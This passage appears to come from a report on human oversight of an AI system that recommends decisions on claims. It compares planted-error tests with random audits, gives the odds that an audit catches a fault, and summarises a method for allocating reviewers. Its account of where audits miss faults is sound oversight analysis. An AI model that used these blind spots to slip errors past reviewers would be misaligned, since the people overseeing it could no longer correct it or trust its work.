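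If planting errors only makes reviewers more willing to reject recommendations, they will also reject more correct ones. Reviewers who see only the AI's recommendations may have no way to tell planted errors from correct recommendations. In that case, planting more errors would only teach them to reject more recommendations at random.

Planted errors need to be varied, because in the spacecraft experiments practice with one kind of failure did little to protect people from another. They are also limited to errors that someone has thought of. If nobody in an office has thought about currencies, nobody will plant a denial based on yen, and the clerks could score perfectly on every test while missing that fault.

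### Random audits with the full data

A random audit can find errors without anyone having to guess where they are. The office picks recommendations at random, including those that clerks accepted and those the system decided alone, and an auditor decides each claim again from the complete file. Because the sample is small, the auditor has time to do this before seeing the recommendation. Reading four of the eighty files would take 24 minutes.

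If a fault affects a share q of all cases, the chance that a random sample of n cases contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

In the accounting system, where about 9.5% of automatically accepted answers would be wrong, 30 audits would have a 95% chance of including an error. If misread yen invoices affected 1% of claims, it would take about 300 audits, or 30 hours of reading, to have the same chance of including one. Auditing five claims from every country would be sure to include some from Japan, but someone would first have to decide that it was worth sampling by country.

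An auditor who finds one wrong denial may still miss the fault behind it. To find that fault, the auditor has to ask why the system misread the bill and then open other claims from Japan. An auditor from outside the team may be more likely to ask why.

An office can also use early audits to decide where to look next. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026), in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, consider how to divide a fixed budget of human answers among many tasks. If the aim is to estimate an average for each task, the number of answers should be proportional to

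√(wA/c)

where w is the task's importance, c is the cost of one answer, and A is the variation in human answers that the AI's predictions leave unexplained. Nobody knows A in advance, so their method estimates it as the answers come in.

In simulations, this method matched the accuracy of an even division with up to 22.7% fewer human answers. On a real survey with 68 questions, the saving was at most 4.5%. Ye and colleagues were estimating averages, not looking for individual errors, so an audit office might save more or less. If the saving is as small as in the survey, an office that spreads its audits evenly would need only slightly more of them.

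Audits can also show which reviewers catch errors, while records of reviewers' behaviour may not. Sinha and Pandey gave bookkeepers a score that rewarded quick, consistent decisions and few changes of mind. Among bookkeepers who rarely revised their own work, those whose corrections were usually overturned by colleagues scored higher on average (76.2) than those whose corrections were nearly always left in place (70.1). Colleagues' verdicts are themselves an imperfect standard, because a correction also stands if nobody looks at it again, whereas an auditor decides the case from the file.
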